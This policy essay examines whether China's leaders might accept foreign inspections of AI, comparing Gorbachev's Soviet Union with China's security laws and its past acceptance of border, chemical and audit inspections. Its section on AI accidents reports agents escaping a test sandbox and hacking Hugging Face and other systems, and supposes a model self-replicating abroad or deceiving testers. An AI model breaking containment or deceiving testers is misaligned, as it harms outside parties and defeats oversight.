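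The Chinese experts also seem to lack Velikhov's standing with the armed forces. His research had brought him into contact with the arms industry, so he could tell Gorbachev which secrets were worth keeping, and he knew the lasers at Sary Shagan were not worth keeping secret. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, where companies and universities understand frontier AI best while governments make the decisions. Zhou is probably best placed to bridge it, since he runs a state-backed laboratory. But there is no public sign that he or anyone else in the circle has told Xi that some AI secrets could safely be shared.

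Xi also has no obvious counterpart to Yakovlev. Wang Huning, a former politics professor on the Politburo Standing Committee, is the scholar who has risen highest under him. Both Yakovlev and Wang spent time at American universities when they were young. Yakovlev later pressed for openness, but Wang wrote a book about America's contradictions after a visit in 1988 and has spent much of his career strengthening the party's ideology.

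Gorbachev was also easier to persuade. He had stopped testing before Cochran thought of the stations, and he wanted evidence to use against Reagan's objections. His advisers mostly showed him ways of getting something he already wanted. Xi has warned about losing control of AI, but he has not asked for a limit on it that would require foreign checks, so his experts would probably have to persuade him to seek one first. If he did, he could draw on existing proposals by Dong and others.

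China's nuclear-test policy is the best evidence that Chinese scientists can influence the leadership. In 1986 the weapons designers Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min warned that the United States and the Soviet Union had tested enough to accept a ban, and that a ban would leave China behind. They urged the leadership to finish China's essential tests first, and it took their advice. Contacts with American scientists grew from the late 1980s, and some Chinese weapons scientists became specialists in arms control. China held its last test in July 1996 and signed the test-ban treaty two months later.

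It is uncertain how much credit the scientists deserve for China's decision to sign the treaty. Alastair Iain Johnston, an American political scientist, argues in *Social States* (2008) that Beijing signed largely because it cared about its international image and did not want to be blamed for wrecking the treaty. Scientists probably had more influence over the timing, by telling leaders when China could safely stop testing. They also had an advantage over Yao and Xue, because they had built the weapons and could speak for the programme that the treaty would restrict. Their equivalents today would be the engineers who train China's leading models and the officials who buy them for the army and the security services. Hardly any of these people have said publicly what they think of inspections.

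## Does the Communist Party doubt its own system?

China's leaders show little of the doubt about secrecy that helped Gorbachev accept inspectors. Gorbachev came to think that secrecy was weakening the Soviet Union. Xi thinks the Soviet party fell because it lost control of ideas and the army, and under him party officials have had to study that lesson. His government has many worries, including AI, but it usually responds by tightening control.

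### How Soviet leaders came to distrust secrecy

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was doing worse than its leaders admitted in public. Shops often ran out of basic goods, and men's life expectancy had been falling since the mid-1960s. The army had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, expecting a short campaign, and was still fighting there when Gorbachev took office. Newspapers carried pictures of soldiers building schools and printed almost nothing about the dead. In February 1986 Gorbachev called the war "a bleeding wound", and in 1988 the government announced that more than 13,000 Soviet soldiers had died.

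Some Soviet leaders had already lost faith in how their country was run. Gorbachev recalled telling his wife, the night before the party chose him as leader, "We can't go on living like this." Shevardnadze had told him a few months earlier that everything was rotten.

Secrecy made these problems harder to fix. When infant mortality rose in the 1970s, the Soviet government stopped publishing the figures, and after several poor harvests it stopped publishing grain figures too. Officials also deceived one another. In Uzbekistan they reported huge amounts of cotton that nobody had grown, and Moscow paid for it.

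Gorbachev responded with glasnost, which means roughly "openness" or "publicity". He encouraged newspapers to expose failures that ministries had hidden, partly because he wanted allies against officials who were blocking his reforms. The government resumed publishing the missing statistics. In December 1986 Gorbachev let Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and the country's best-known dissident, return to Moscow from internal exile.

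Most of glasnost came after June 1986, so it cannot explain why Gorbachev overruled Marshal Akhromeyev on inspections that month. But glasnost and his acceptance of inspections both reflected his suspicion that officials used secrecy to protect themselves. After Chernobyl, he complained to the Politburo that the nuclear industry had long kept its problems from the party's leaders. Having just learned that, he would probably have given less weight to a general's warning that foreign inspectors were spies.

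Gorbachev did not doubt that the party would stay in power, and he expected openness to strengthen it. Hardly anyone in Moscow in 1986 thought the Soviet Union would collapse within six years. Chinese leaders know that it did, which makes it much harder for any of them to repeat his experiment.

### What the Chinese party learned from 1991

The party's explanation of the Soviet collapse has changed over time. According to The Diplomat's *The CCP's Changing Understanding of the Soviet Union's Collapse* (2022), a study the party carried out between 1993 and 2004 mainly blamed the Soviet system itself, citing its entrenched leaders, dogmatic ideology and stagnant economy. The American political scientist David Shambaugh, who compiled the party's findings, listed six international causes. The West was responsible for only two, containment and "peaceful evolution" (the party's term for Western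 efforts to change communist countries from within). The study encouraged modest reforms, including competitive elections in some townships.

Even then, some leaders blamed Gorbachev personally. In 2004 Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, called him a traitor to socialism. By 2011, when the party carried out new research for the twentieth anniversary of the Soviet collapse, Gorbachev had become the main culprit. In this account, he had weakened the party's role, given up its monopoly on ideology and privatised state companies too quickly, while the West supported a disloyal faction inside the country.

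Xi put still more weight on ideology. In December 2012, a few weeks after becoming party leader, he gave a speech to officials in the southern province of Guangdong. The party has never published it, and outsiders know of it through quotations that Gao Yu, an independent journalist in Beijing, published in *Beijing Observation* in January 2013. According to Gao (2013), Xi said that Soviet officials had lost their beliefs and that rejecting Lenin and Stalin had confused people's thinking. He also said that the Soviet party had lost control of its army, which stood aside when hardliners tried to remove Gorbachev in 1991, and that in the end "nobody was man enough to stand up and resist."

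The quotations are probably genuine. Three insiders who had seen copies of the speech confirmed them to the New York Times, which reported the speech the following month (Buckley 2013, *Vows of Change in China Belie Private Warning*). Xi has also made some of the same points in an official text. In 2019 the party journal *Qiushi* published excerpts from a January 2013 speech in which, according to Newsweek, he discussed Moscow's errors before the Soviet collapse.

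In April 2013 the party's General Office, which runs the central leadership's paperwork, sent officials a confidential notice that became known as Document No. 9. It listed seven dangerous trends, including support for constitutional democracy, civil society and Western ideas of press freedom. Another was "historical nihilism", the party's name for accounts of the past that undermine its own. The notice also accused Western embassies, news organisations and charities in China of cultivating opponents of the government.

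Local newspapers soon reported that officials were studying the notice, and a Chinese-language magazine in the United States printed the full text that September. ChinaFile's *Document 9*, a translation of the notice, expresses confidence that the text is authentic but leaves open whether it represented the whole leadership or one faction. In 2015 a Beijing court sentenced Gao to seven years in prison for leaking a party document to a foreign website. The document was widely reported to be Document No. 9, and her conviction suggests that the authorities considered it real.

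The party has since taught this history to its members. In early 2022 it showed them a film called *Historical Nihilism and the Disintegration of the Soviet Union*, according to Cogitations' *The Cold Wind of Historical Nihilism*. The film blames Soviet leaders for letting in Western ideas by failing to suppress unofficial accounts of history. Local governments published reports of their study sessions, so outsiders know roughly what officials were meant to learn.

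None of these explanations includes arms control as a cause. Shambaugh's six international causes do not include treaties or inspectors, and neither do the four main causes in the 2011 research. The party therefore has no official doctrine that the Stockholm accord or the INF Treaty destroyed the Soviet Union, so Xi has some room to accept inspections without contradicting anything he is known to have said about 1991.

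An official who wanted to recommend inspections would have less room to argue for them. Gorbachev's treaties are the obvious precedent, and citing them would mean praising a man the party blames for the Soviet collapse, the outcome it most fears for itself. There is also less independent research to draw on. The Diplomat reports that Shen Zhihua, one of China's leading historians of the Soviet Union, has had to move his work away from Russia because of new restrictions.

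### Was the arms race to blame?

One lesson that Chinese researchers drew from the Soviet collapse seems to favour restraint. Pei, in *China Can't Win an Arms Race With the US*, writes that they saw a costly arms race with the United States as one of Moscow's biggest mistakes. Shambaugh's list also includes it, as an error that Moscow made by itself. Many in the West share this view, but it is disputed. *The China threat and lessons from the collapse of the Soviet Union*, a Strategist article by someone who worked on Soviet affairs during the Cold War, puts more emphasis on long economic stagnation.

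If Xi believed that racing the Americans had ruined the Soviet Union, he might welcome an agreement that limited frontier AI on both sides. Chinese officials often say that China will not join an arms race.

But the lesson has not stopped China from expanding its nuclear forces. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) points to three large fields of missile silos that China built at the same time, after decades of keeping a small arsenal. Shortly before, senior Chinese nuclear experts had argued that only modest improvements were necessary, and many still did not understand the military reason for the build-up. Zhao, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the order came from the top. In his view, Xi saw the United States as a growing threat to China's existence and hoped that more weapons would make Washington accept China's political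 system.

*China's nuclear arsenal must be strong enough* (2023), a column in the state-run newspaper Global Times, shows how a Chinese nationalist can reconcile the two ideas. Its author thinks the cost of weapons ranked well below rigid ideology and weak technology among the causes of the Soviet collapse. But he draws a major lesson from Moscow's attempt to compete with a stronger rival in every field at once. He concludes that China should have more than a thousand warheads but keep spending a smaller share of its output on defence than the Soviet Union did.

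On this view, China can avoid the Soviet mistake without a treaty by choosing carefully what to spend money on. AI costs China relatively little, so it fits easily into such a strategy. Even if Beijing did want to limit the competition, fear of overspending would give it a reason to accept a cap on AI, but it would need another reason to let Americans check that it was complying.

### What an inspector would face

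In April 2014 Xi set out the "overall national security outlook" at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a party body he chairs. Earlier leaders had used "national security" mainly to mean defence, spying and threats to public order. Xi listed eleven areas, including the economy, culture, technology, information and the environment. Officials have since added others, such as data, space and AI. He called political security the foundation, which in practice means protecting the party's rule comes first.

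This outlook makes it hard to separate a civilian AI laboratory from a secret one. A Chinese company may train a model to answer customers' questions, but officials can see its chips, data and engineers as matters of state security. Three laws would apply this view to an inspector.

| Law | Main provision | What it could mean for an AI inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, in force since September 2021 | Gives the strictest protection to "core data", which concerns national security or the most important parts of the economy. Nobody may give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. | A company could not safely hand over training records on its own authority. |
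| Counter-Espionage Law, revised version in force since July 2023 | Extends spying beyond state secrets to other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests". State security officers may search electronic devices. | Collecting chip counts or copying logs could count as espionage, and so could helping an inspector to do it. |
| State Secrets Law, revised version in force since May 2024 | Requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked. People who have handled state secrets face restrictions after leaving their jobs. | Officials could withhold even unclassified information, and former employees would find it risky to speak to inspectors. |

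The vagueness of these laws matters as much as their penalties. An engineer in a Chinese data centre cannot reliably tell which facts concern "national security and interests". If an inspector asked how many chips had failed that month, it would be safest not to answer. Interviews would hardly work without a written guarantee of protection.

In March 2023, before the revised espionage law took effect, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. The government later fined the firm for doing statistical research without permission. The employees spent about two years in detention, while the police could not detain the firm's foreign managers. Chinese staff who helped foreign inspectors would worry about similar treatment.

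However, these laws would not prevent the leadership from accepting inspections. The Data Security Law allows the authorities to handle foreign requests for data under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. The State Secrets Law lets government bodies share secrets with foreigners if they follow official rules. China's legislature could also ratify an agreement that protected inspectors and the people who spoke to them. Beijing would have to write these protections before the first visit, and a draft would be good evidence that it was serious.

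Soviet law was almost as restrictive towards foreigners as Chinese law is now. In January 1984, the month the Stockholm conference opened, Moscow made it a crime to pass officials' work secrets to foreign organisations, even when they were not state secrets. The KGB was still enforcing such laws when American seismologists arrived near Semipalatinsk two years later. Gorbachev could make exceptions to Soviet secrecy without abolishing it first, and so could Xi. China's laws show how far its leadership has moved away from openness, but a leader who wanted inspectors could quickly make exceptions to them.

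### Chen Yixin's warning about AI

The Ministry of State Security, which gathers foreign intelligence and catches spies at home, would have a large part in any decision about inspectors. Greitens (2025), who studies Chinese security policy, finds that the ministry has become more visible and apparently more influential under Xi. Its minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the country's internet regulator.

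Chen wrote that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June, and he treated the technology as both a great opportunity and a danger. He first warned that hostile forces could use AI-generated text, pictures and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict at very little cost. He called this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security," according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also wrote that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and attack important infrastructure.

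He warned that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather state data, trade secrets and personal information. He also blamed Chinese users who send sensitive material abroad by entering it into foreign AI products. Inspections would raise some of the same concerns, because Chinese laboratories would be showing foreigners some of the same kinds of information, though on agreed terms.

His remedies are mostly domestic. He wants closer coordination between ministries, stricter security reviews, more research on Chinese chips and software, and laws covering every stage from research to use. He also proposes a platform for monitoring AI risks and giving early warning. In *2026* (Cowhig, 2026), a translation of the article's opening, Chen describes security as a baseline requirement and innovation as the main driving force, so he is not asking China to slow down.

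The article appeared the day after Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development and for cooperation with China on it. Chen did not mention such calls. *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, found no sign that the timing was coordinated. It described the article as one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI, but said it viewed the risks mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and rivalry.

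Chen also accused countries that lead in AI of using national security as an excuse to restrict technology. Washington is unlikely to find this persuasive, since his own ministry enforces some of the broadest security laws in the world. But the accusation suggests that he would probably see an American request to inspect Chinese data centres as another attempt to present commercial interests as security concerns.

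His proposals could make inspections easier in one respect. A national monitoring platform might require Chinese companies to tell their own government where their chips are and what they are used for. If Beijing ever agreed to share some of these records, inspectors could start checking them on their first visit. For now, the platform would help the party supervise Chinese companies, and Chen's article doesn't suggest that foreigners would see any of its data.

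### How confident are China's leaders?

Xi often speaks as though history were on China's side. In January 2021 he told officials that time and momentum favoured China. Since then China has produced AI models that by some measures rival American ones, and has used its control of rare earths to resist American trade pressure.

Officials took a similar tone when Amodei published his essay. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering" and confrontation would disrupt the governance of AI. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, said that *Global Times* had dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". Officials had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips away from China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington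 restricted China's computing power at the same time.

But China has been hiding bad news, which confident governments do not usually do. In August 2023 the statistics office stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate after it passed 21%. It resumed several months later with a new method that excluded students and gave a lower number. In late 2024 the Ministry of State Security warned people against disparaging the economy, according to one of Cowhig's translations. Soviet officials hid harvest and infant mortality figures for similar reasons.

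The party is also becoming more protective of its past. Ámbito's *Cincuenta años después de la Revolución Cultural* (2026) describes a museum in the hills outside the port of Shantou that was once China's only one about the horrors of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of 1966–1976. A retired deputy mayor who had suffered in the campaign opened it in 2005, and the government closed it for "renovation" in 2016. A reporter who visited this autumn found the building padlocked, its inscriptions covered with cement or yellow paint, and signs displaying the party's official values. Under Gorbachev, by contrast, Soviet newspapers began to publish accounts of Stalin's crimes.

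Many in Washington see the purges as a symptom of a suspicious and weakening leadership. An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, summarised in Digi24's *Generalii dispar, dosarele rămân* (2026), instead describes them as a method the party has used for almost a century to enforce discipline. The purges are weak evidence about whether Xi doubts the system, since a leader might expel dozens of generals because he feared for the party or because he felt strong enough to do it.

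Chen's other writing is anxious in tone. His April 2026 article in *Qiushi*, translated as *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen 2026), calls for "a mindset of vigilance in times of stability". Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) counts six kinds of threat in the article, from foreign-backed subversion to the great powers' contest over technology. But warning of threats is part of a state security minister's job, and a list of dangers can help him win money and staff. The *Global Times* columnist, who is not a dissident, admitted that the sense of crisis had gone too far in some parts of Chinese society.

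Chinese leaders seem confident about the country's growing power but nervous about the party's hold on its own people. Gorbachev's view in 1986 was roughly the reverse. He thought the economy was failing but took the party's position for granted, so opening up looked like a reform he could safely make. For Xi, openness puts what matters most to him, the party's hold on power, at risk, and the country's successes give him little reason to take that risk.

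Inspecting AI chips need not involve this kind of openness, though. A few foreign engineers counting machines in a locked hall would do nothing to spread constitutional democracy. The party already lets in many tourists, foreign companies and exchange students without losing control. If Xi became convinced that inspectors would learn only what the agreement allowed, he could treat inspections as a technical matter, and the Soviet collapse in 1991 would have little bearing on his decision. His security officials would have to accept that reasoning or be overruled, and their laws and articles suggest they would resist.

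### Could an AI accident change their minds?

A serious accident might shake the leadership's confidence, but the accidents of 2026 probably strengthened it. In July, AI agents built on OpenAI's models were supposed to be isolated during a test of hacking skills, but they broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. METR, an American research group that investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. Anthropic disclosed that summer that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests.

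American companies built all of these models and ran the tests. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that American laboratories had been careless and that Washington should supervise them better. He could also point out that Chinese developers publish many models on Hugging Face, which made China a possible victim. None of this would lead him to think that foreigners needed to inspect Chinese data centres. He might well want American ones inspected, which reciprocal inspection would allow, but Beijing has not asked for it.

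An accident involving a Chinese model would be a harder test. China's two great epidemics of this century suggest how its leaders might respond.

SARS, a lung disease, appeared in Guangdong in November 2002, and officials at first concealed how far it had spread. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, told journalists that hospitals in Beijing had many more SARS patients than the government admitted. Later that month the leadership dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's count of confirmed cases from 37 to 339. Over the next few years the government built a national system for reporting infectious diseases and stopped treating the death tolls of natural disasters as state secrets. Exposure led to more openness, but the authorities still detained Jiang in 2004 after he criticised the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

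Covid-19 began in a similar way but led to more secrecy. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. His death from the disease in February caused an outburst of anger online, and the leadership replaced the top party officials in Wuhan and its province. It then tightened control over information and research on the virus. When Australia called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic's origins, Beijing put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine, officially for unrelated trade reasons. Beijing took a year to admit the World Health Organization's main team sent to study the origins.

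Two differences probably explain much of the contrast. In 2003 China had only recently joined the World Trade Organization, and its leaders badly wanted foreign investors to trust them. By 2020 it was far richer and depended less on foreign goodwill. The second difference is that SARS embarrassed China while doing little harm in most other countries, whereas by the middle of 2020 the United States was recording far more Covid-19 deaths than China. Chinese officials presented this as proof that their system worked better, and the epidemic strengthened their confidence even though it began with a failure in China.

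The Covid-19 response is the better guide to an AI accident because it is the more recent of the two and Xi was in charge of it. If a Chinese model caused serious damage, his government would probably punish the company and some local officials, tighten supervision and limit what the public could learn. It might explain the accident privately to Washington through the AI incident channel. The government would be slow to let foreigners investigate, particularly if American models had recently done something worse.

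An accident would be more likely to lead to inspections if China could not deal with it alone. If a Chinese model escaped and copied itself onto servers in many countries, and investigators abroad needed details of its weights and training to find and remove the copies, foreign governments would have a concrete reason to ask for access and China would have a reason to give it. But Beijing could instead send them a file or a team of its own experts, and regard the matter as closed once the copies were gone. Gorbachev made a much larger commitment than help with a single emergency, because he accepted inspectors at future exercises that nobody had yet planned.

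Outsiders might also fail to notice an accident inside China. Winds carried radiation from Chernobyl across Europe, and Sweden detected it before Moscow admitted anything. But if a model deceived its testers in a Shanghai laboratory, or broke out of a test onto the company's network, the evidence would be only on Chinese computers. Under the State Secrets Law, an engineer who found that evidence could not tell a foreign colleague about it without first learning whether it was secret.

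## When has China accepted foreign inspectors, and when has it refused?

China has accepted foreign inspectors more often than its reputation suggests. Russian and Central Asian officers inspect Chinese army units near the border every year, and American inspectors have read Chinese auditors' files since 2022. But China refuses to open its nuclear forces to inspectors, and in 2021 it rejected a second investigation into the origins of Covid-19. It accepted inspectors without having a leader like Gorbachev or changing its doctrine. In most cases, it had limited what they could see and stood to lose something by refusing. This suggests that hard bargaining could bring some AI inspections without a Gorbachev-style turn.

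### Foreign officers on the Chinese side of the border

In April 1996 the presidents of China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan met in Shanghai and signed an agreement on building military confidence along their borders (*Agreement between Russian Federation, Republic of Kazakstan, Kyrgyz Republic, Republic of Tajikistan*, 1996). A year later, in Moscow, they agreed to cap the troops and weapons each side could keep within 100 kilometres of the border. Russia and the three Central Asian states, which had inherited parts of the Soviet frontier, act as one side.

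Both sides check the limits by visiting each other's units. They hold eight inspections a year, in four rounds, according to China Military Online's *China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan co-organize first round of border disarmament compliance* (2026). A joint team from the four former Soviet states inspected the eastern part of the China–Russia border from 27 May to 4 June 2026. That same week, a Chinese team spent two days at Russian bases, according to Shi's *Chinese military team inspects Russia bases as Putin hails ‘natural allies’* (2026). Each round therefore seems to include one visit each way, which would mean about four a year in China. The Stockholm Document never required a state to accept more than three a year.

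The visits include combat units. In late August, while Russia was at war in Ukraine, a team of Chinese officers inspected a rocket artillery formation near Russia's Pacific coast, according to Interfax's *Представители КНР проинспектировали объекты Восточного военного округа в Приморье* (2026).

China gained a quiet northern border. Chinese and Soviet soldiers had fought there in 1969, and Moscow later stationed dozens of divisions along it. The agreements made the removal of that threat permanent and left the Chinese armed forces freer to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. In April 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi was still praising the agreements as an example to other countries, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Sends Congratulatory Letter on the 30th Anniversary of Signing* (2026).

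These inspections are the closest China has come to the terms Gorbachev accepted at Stockholm, because they are reciprocal and concern the army. China accepted them before it settled the last of its border disputes with Russia in 2004. But the agreements leave out long-range nuclear missiles, and the two countries are now close partners. The June round included symposiums, visits to border cities and sports. Inspectors from a rival looking for evidence of cheating would be much less welcome.

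### Chemical plants, nuclear sites and the test ban

China was a founding member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997. Members declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit a selection of them. The convention also allows challenge inspections anywhere on a member's territory, though the host may cover equipment and papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The OPCW's executive council can block a request it considers frivolous, but only by a three-quarters vote.

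By the end of 2024 China had received 701 OPCW inspections, more than any other member, according to the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). That is about 25 a year, and 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites. Many of the rest probably concerned chemical weapons that Japanese troops abandoned in China during the Second World War. Beijing wants the OPCW to check Japan's clean-up more closely, so inspections also serve its own interests. Membership also protected China's growing chemical industry, because the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it.

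China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention despite a recent grievance. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, Beijing let Saudi officials search the ship in a Saudi port with American advisers present. They found none of the chemicals, but Washington refused to apologise. The incident gave Chinese officials reason to suspect that an American demand for inspection may rest on bad intelligence. No government has requested a challenge inspection under the convention, so the 701 visits don't show how China would respond to an accusation.

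The International Atomic Energy Agency has much less access. China is one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which do not have to accept the agency's inspections. In the late 1980s it volunteered a list of civilian facilities that the agency could choose to inspect. In 2002 it became the first of the five to bring an Additional Protocol into force. The protocol, which China signed in 1998, mainly requires it to report nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. The protocol exposed little, and it helped China look like a responsible nuclear exporter before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, in 2004.

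The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would be more intrusive. A member that suspected a secret nuclear explosion could request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres around the suspected site. Chinese negotiators tried to make such inspections hard to start. They objected to requests based on national technical means, which would favour countries with the best satellites, and they wanted approval to require more than a simple majority of the treaty's 51-member executive council. In August 1996 Washington agreed to require at least 30 votes. China signed the following month.

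China has not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Neither has the United States, and the treaty cannot take effect until both countries and several others ratify it. Beijing has therefore endorsed compulsory inspection of its test site without having to admit any inspectors. China does help run the treaty's monitoring network. Since December 2016 the treaty's preparatory organisation has certified six stations in China, most recently one in Kunming that detects low-frequency sound. This arrangement suits Beijing because Chinese staff operate the stations and no foreigner needs to visit a military site.

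### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit files

The best example of China accepting inspections under pressure comes from finance. Companies that sell shares in the United States must have an auditor check their accounts, and since the early 2000s the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected those auditors. The PCAOB works in more than 50 countries and territories, but the authorities obstructed its inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong for more than a decade, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2022).

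Beijing gave legal reasons for keeping the inspectors out. As The Accountant explains, Chinese law required companies to keep records of their business in China inside the country, and secrecy laws restricted foreigners' access to them. Auditors who handed over their papers risked breaking Chinese law, while those who withheld them broke American law. The two sides signed a memorandum on enforcement in 2013 and arranged a trial inspection of one mainland firm in 2016, but the stalemate continued, according to Orrick's *The U.S. and China Reach Agreement on Audit Cooperation* (2022).

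In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain with shares listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. In December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB found for three years in a row that Chinese authorities were blocking its inspections of the company's auditor.

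The PCAOB made its first such finding in December 2021. Fifteen accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong had signed the audits of 191 companies together worth about $1.9 trillion, according to the PCAOB. By August 2022 the SEC had named more than 160 Chinese companies that could lose their listings, as TechNode (2022) reported.

Delisting would have hurt China more than the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* estimates that about 200 Chinese companies made up roughly 2.5% of the value of the US market. American exchanges could manage without them, but some of China's best-known companies would have lost access to the world's largest capital market. Several, including Alibaba, had limited that risk by also listing in Hong Kong.

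On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. It gave the Americans three rights that AI inspectors would also want:

- They alone chose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- They could see complete audit papers and keep the information they needed.
- They could interview anyone who had worked on the audits they inspected.

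The SEC said that China could not withhold or black out anything in the audit papers for any reason. Inspectors could read some restricted material, such as personal data, but not take it away, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight of registered accounting*.

Chinese officials described the same agreement differently. According to China Justice Observer's *China and US sign audit oversight cooperation agreement*, they stressed that its terms bound both sides equally and gave Chinese regulators the right to inspect audit firms in the United States. They also said that the Chinese side would obtain the papers and pass them to the Americans, as Beijing Review's *Fact Check* explains. Both accounts can be true, because the Americans chose the files and saw all of them, while Beijing could say that foreigners had not taken them directly. Vague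 wording about aircraft served a similar purpose at Stockholm.

Beijing also reduced what the inspectors could find. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. In April 2022, Chinese regulators had proposed dropping a rule that they conduct most on-site inspections themselves. The final version of the revised rules, which took effect in 2023, required companies to get official approval before giving auditors documents containing state secrets. China could then let Americans read complete audit files because it had tried to keep secrets out of them.

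The inspections began in Hong Kong in September 2022. National Law Review's *PCAOB confirms complete access to inspect and investigate Chinese auditing firms* describes 30 staff spending nine weeks there inspecting audits of eight companies, including state-owned companies and others in sensitive industries. TMTPost names the audit firms as KPMG's mainland Chinese affiliate and PwC in Hong Kong. On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access and cancelled its 2021 finding.

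The inspectors found serious failings in all four KPMG audits they examined and in three of the four from PwC. The board's chair, Erica Williams, argued that these findings showed the process was working, according to the Jim Hamilton blog (2022).

The agreement has lasted, and inspections that started in Hong Kong now take place on the mainland. The PCAOB's *All International Updates* records the first inspection reports in May 2023 and $7.9 million in fines on three Chinese firms and four individuals that November. In July 2025 the board revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm over its work for Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). In October 2026 the board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior Chinese regulators in Beijing, according to China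 Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

The threat of a trading ban has also lasted. In 2022 the SEC stressed that the PCAOB would reassess its access every year, according to CCH. That December, Congress shortened the period before a ban from three years to two. Washington has recently been examining the agreement more closely. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that during Logothetis's visit the Americans repeated that they would not lower their standards and that cooperation depended on continued full access.

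Williams said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created", according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. She had reason to praise Congress, but the timing supports her claim. Talks had failed for more than a decade before the law passed, and American inspectors were at work 21 months after it did.

The audit agreement would not count as a Gorbachev-style turn. Regulators signed it, and no Chinese leader publicly gave up the principle that foreign officials should stay out. China can also end access whenever it is willing to accept the consequences. But the Americans got nearly everything they asked for.

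### Why China keeps its nuclear forces closed

China has never let foreigners inspect its nuclear weapons or published how many it has. SIPRI estimated about 600 warheads in 2025, compared with about 3,700 in the US military stockpile.

The government defended this secrecy in its November 2025 white paper, its first on arms control in 20 years. It argued that each country should decide for itself how open to be, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most in current conditions. It called its defensive strategy and its promise never to use nuclear weapons first "the most practical measure of transparency". Inspectors cannot verify a promise of this kind the way they can count warheads.

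Analysts found little new about China's weapons in the paper. Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) noted that it revealed little about the reasons for China's build-up. Toda Peace Institute's *China’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* noted the lack of any commitment to verification. The passages on military AI in China's paper call for human control and an international framework, but do not mention inspections.

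Chinese officials do favour verification when it applies mainly to others. In the white paper they asked Russia and the United States, which have the largest arsenals, to make deep, verifiable cuts. They also supported verification for biological weapons, where the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001. In a 2025 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that discussing how to verify disarmament could not replace disarmament itself, but noted that Chinese experts had helped write two UN reports on verification. China mainly objects to opening its small arsenal to inspection before its rivals have cut their large ones.

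China's secrecy has a military logic, because a country with few missiles can be confident of striking back only if an attacker does not know where they all are. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* suggests that an end to this secrecy might not be a good sign, because it could mean that China was moving away from a defensive posture. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, cited in a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS 2025), traces Beijing's approach to arms control to its position as the weaker nuclear power since 1964.

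In 2020 China declined to join nuclear talks between the United States and Russia, but said it would gladly take part if Washington first cut its arsenal to China's level. At a 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it opposed greater openness and a halt to the production of nuclear material for weapons, according to *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* (Meier and Staack, 2022). In July 2024 it suspended arms-control talks with Washington over US weapons sales to Taiwan. The Pentagon sees "no appetite" in Beijing for such talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*.

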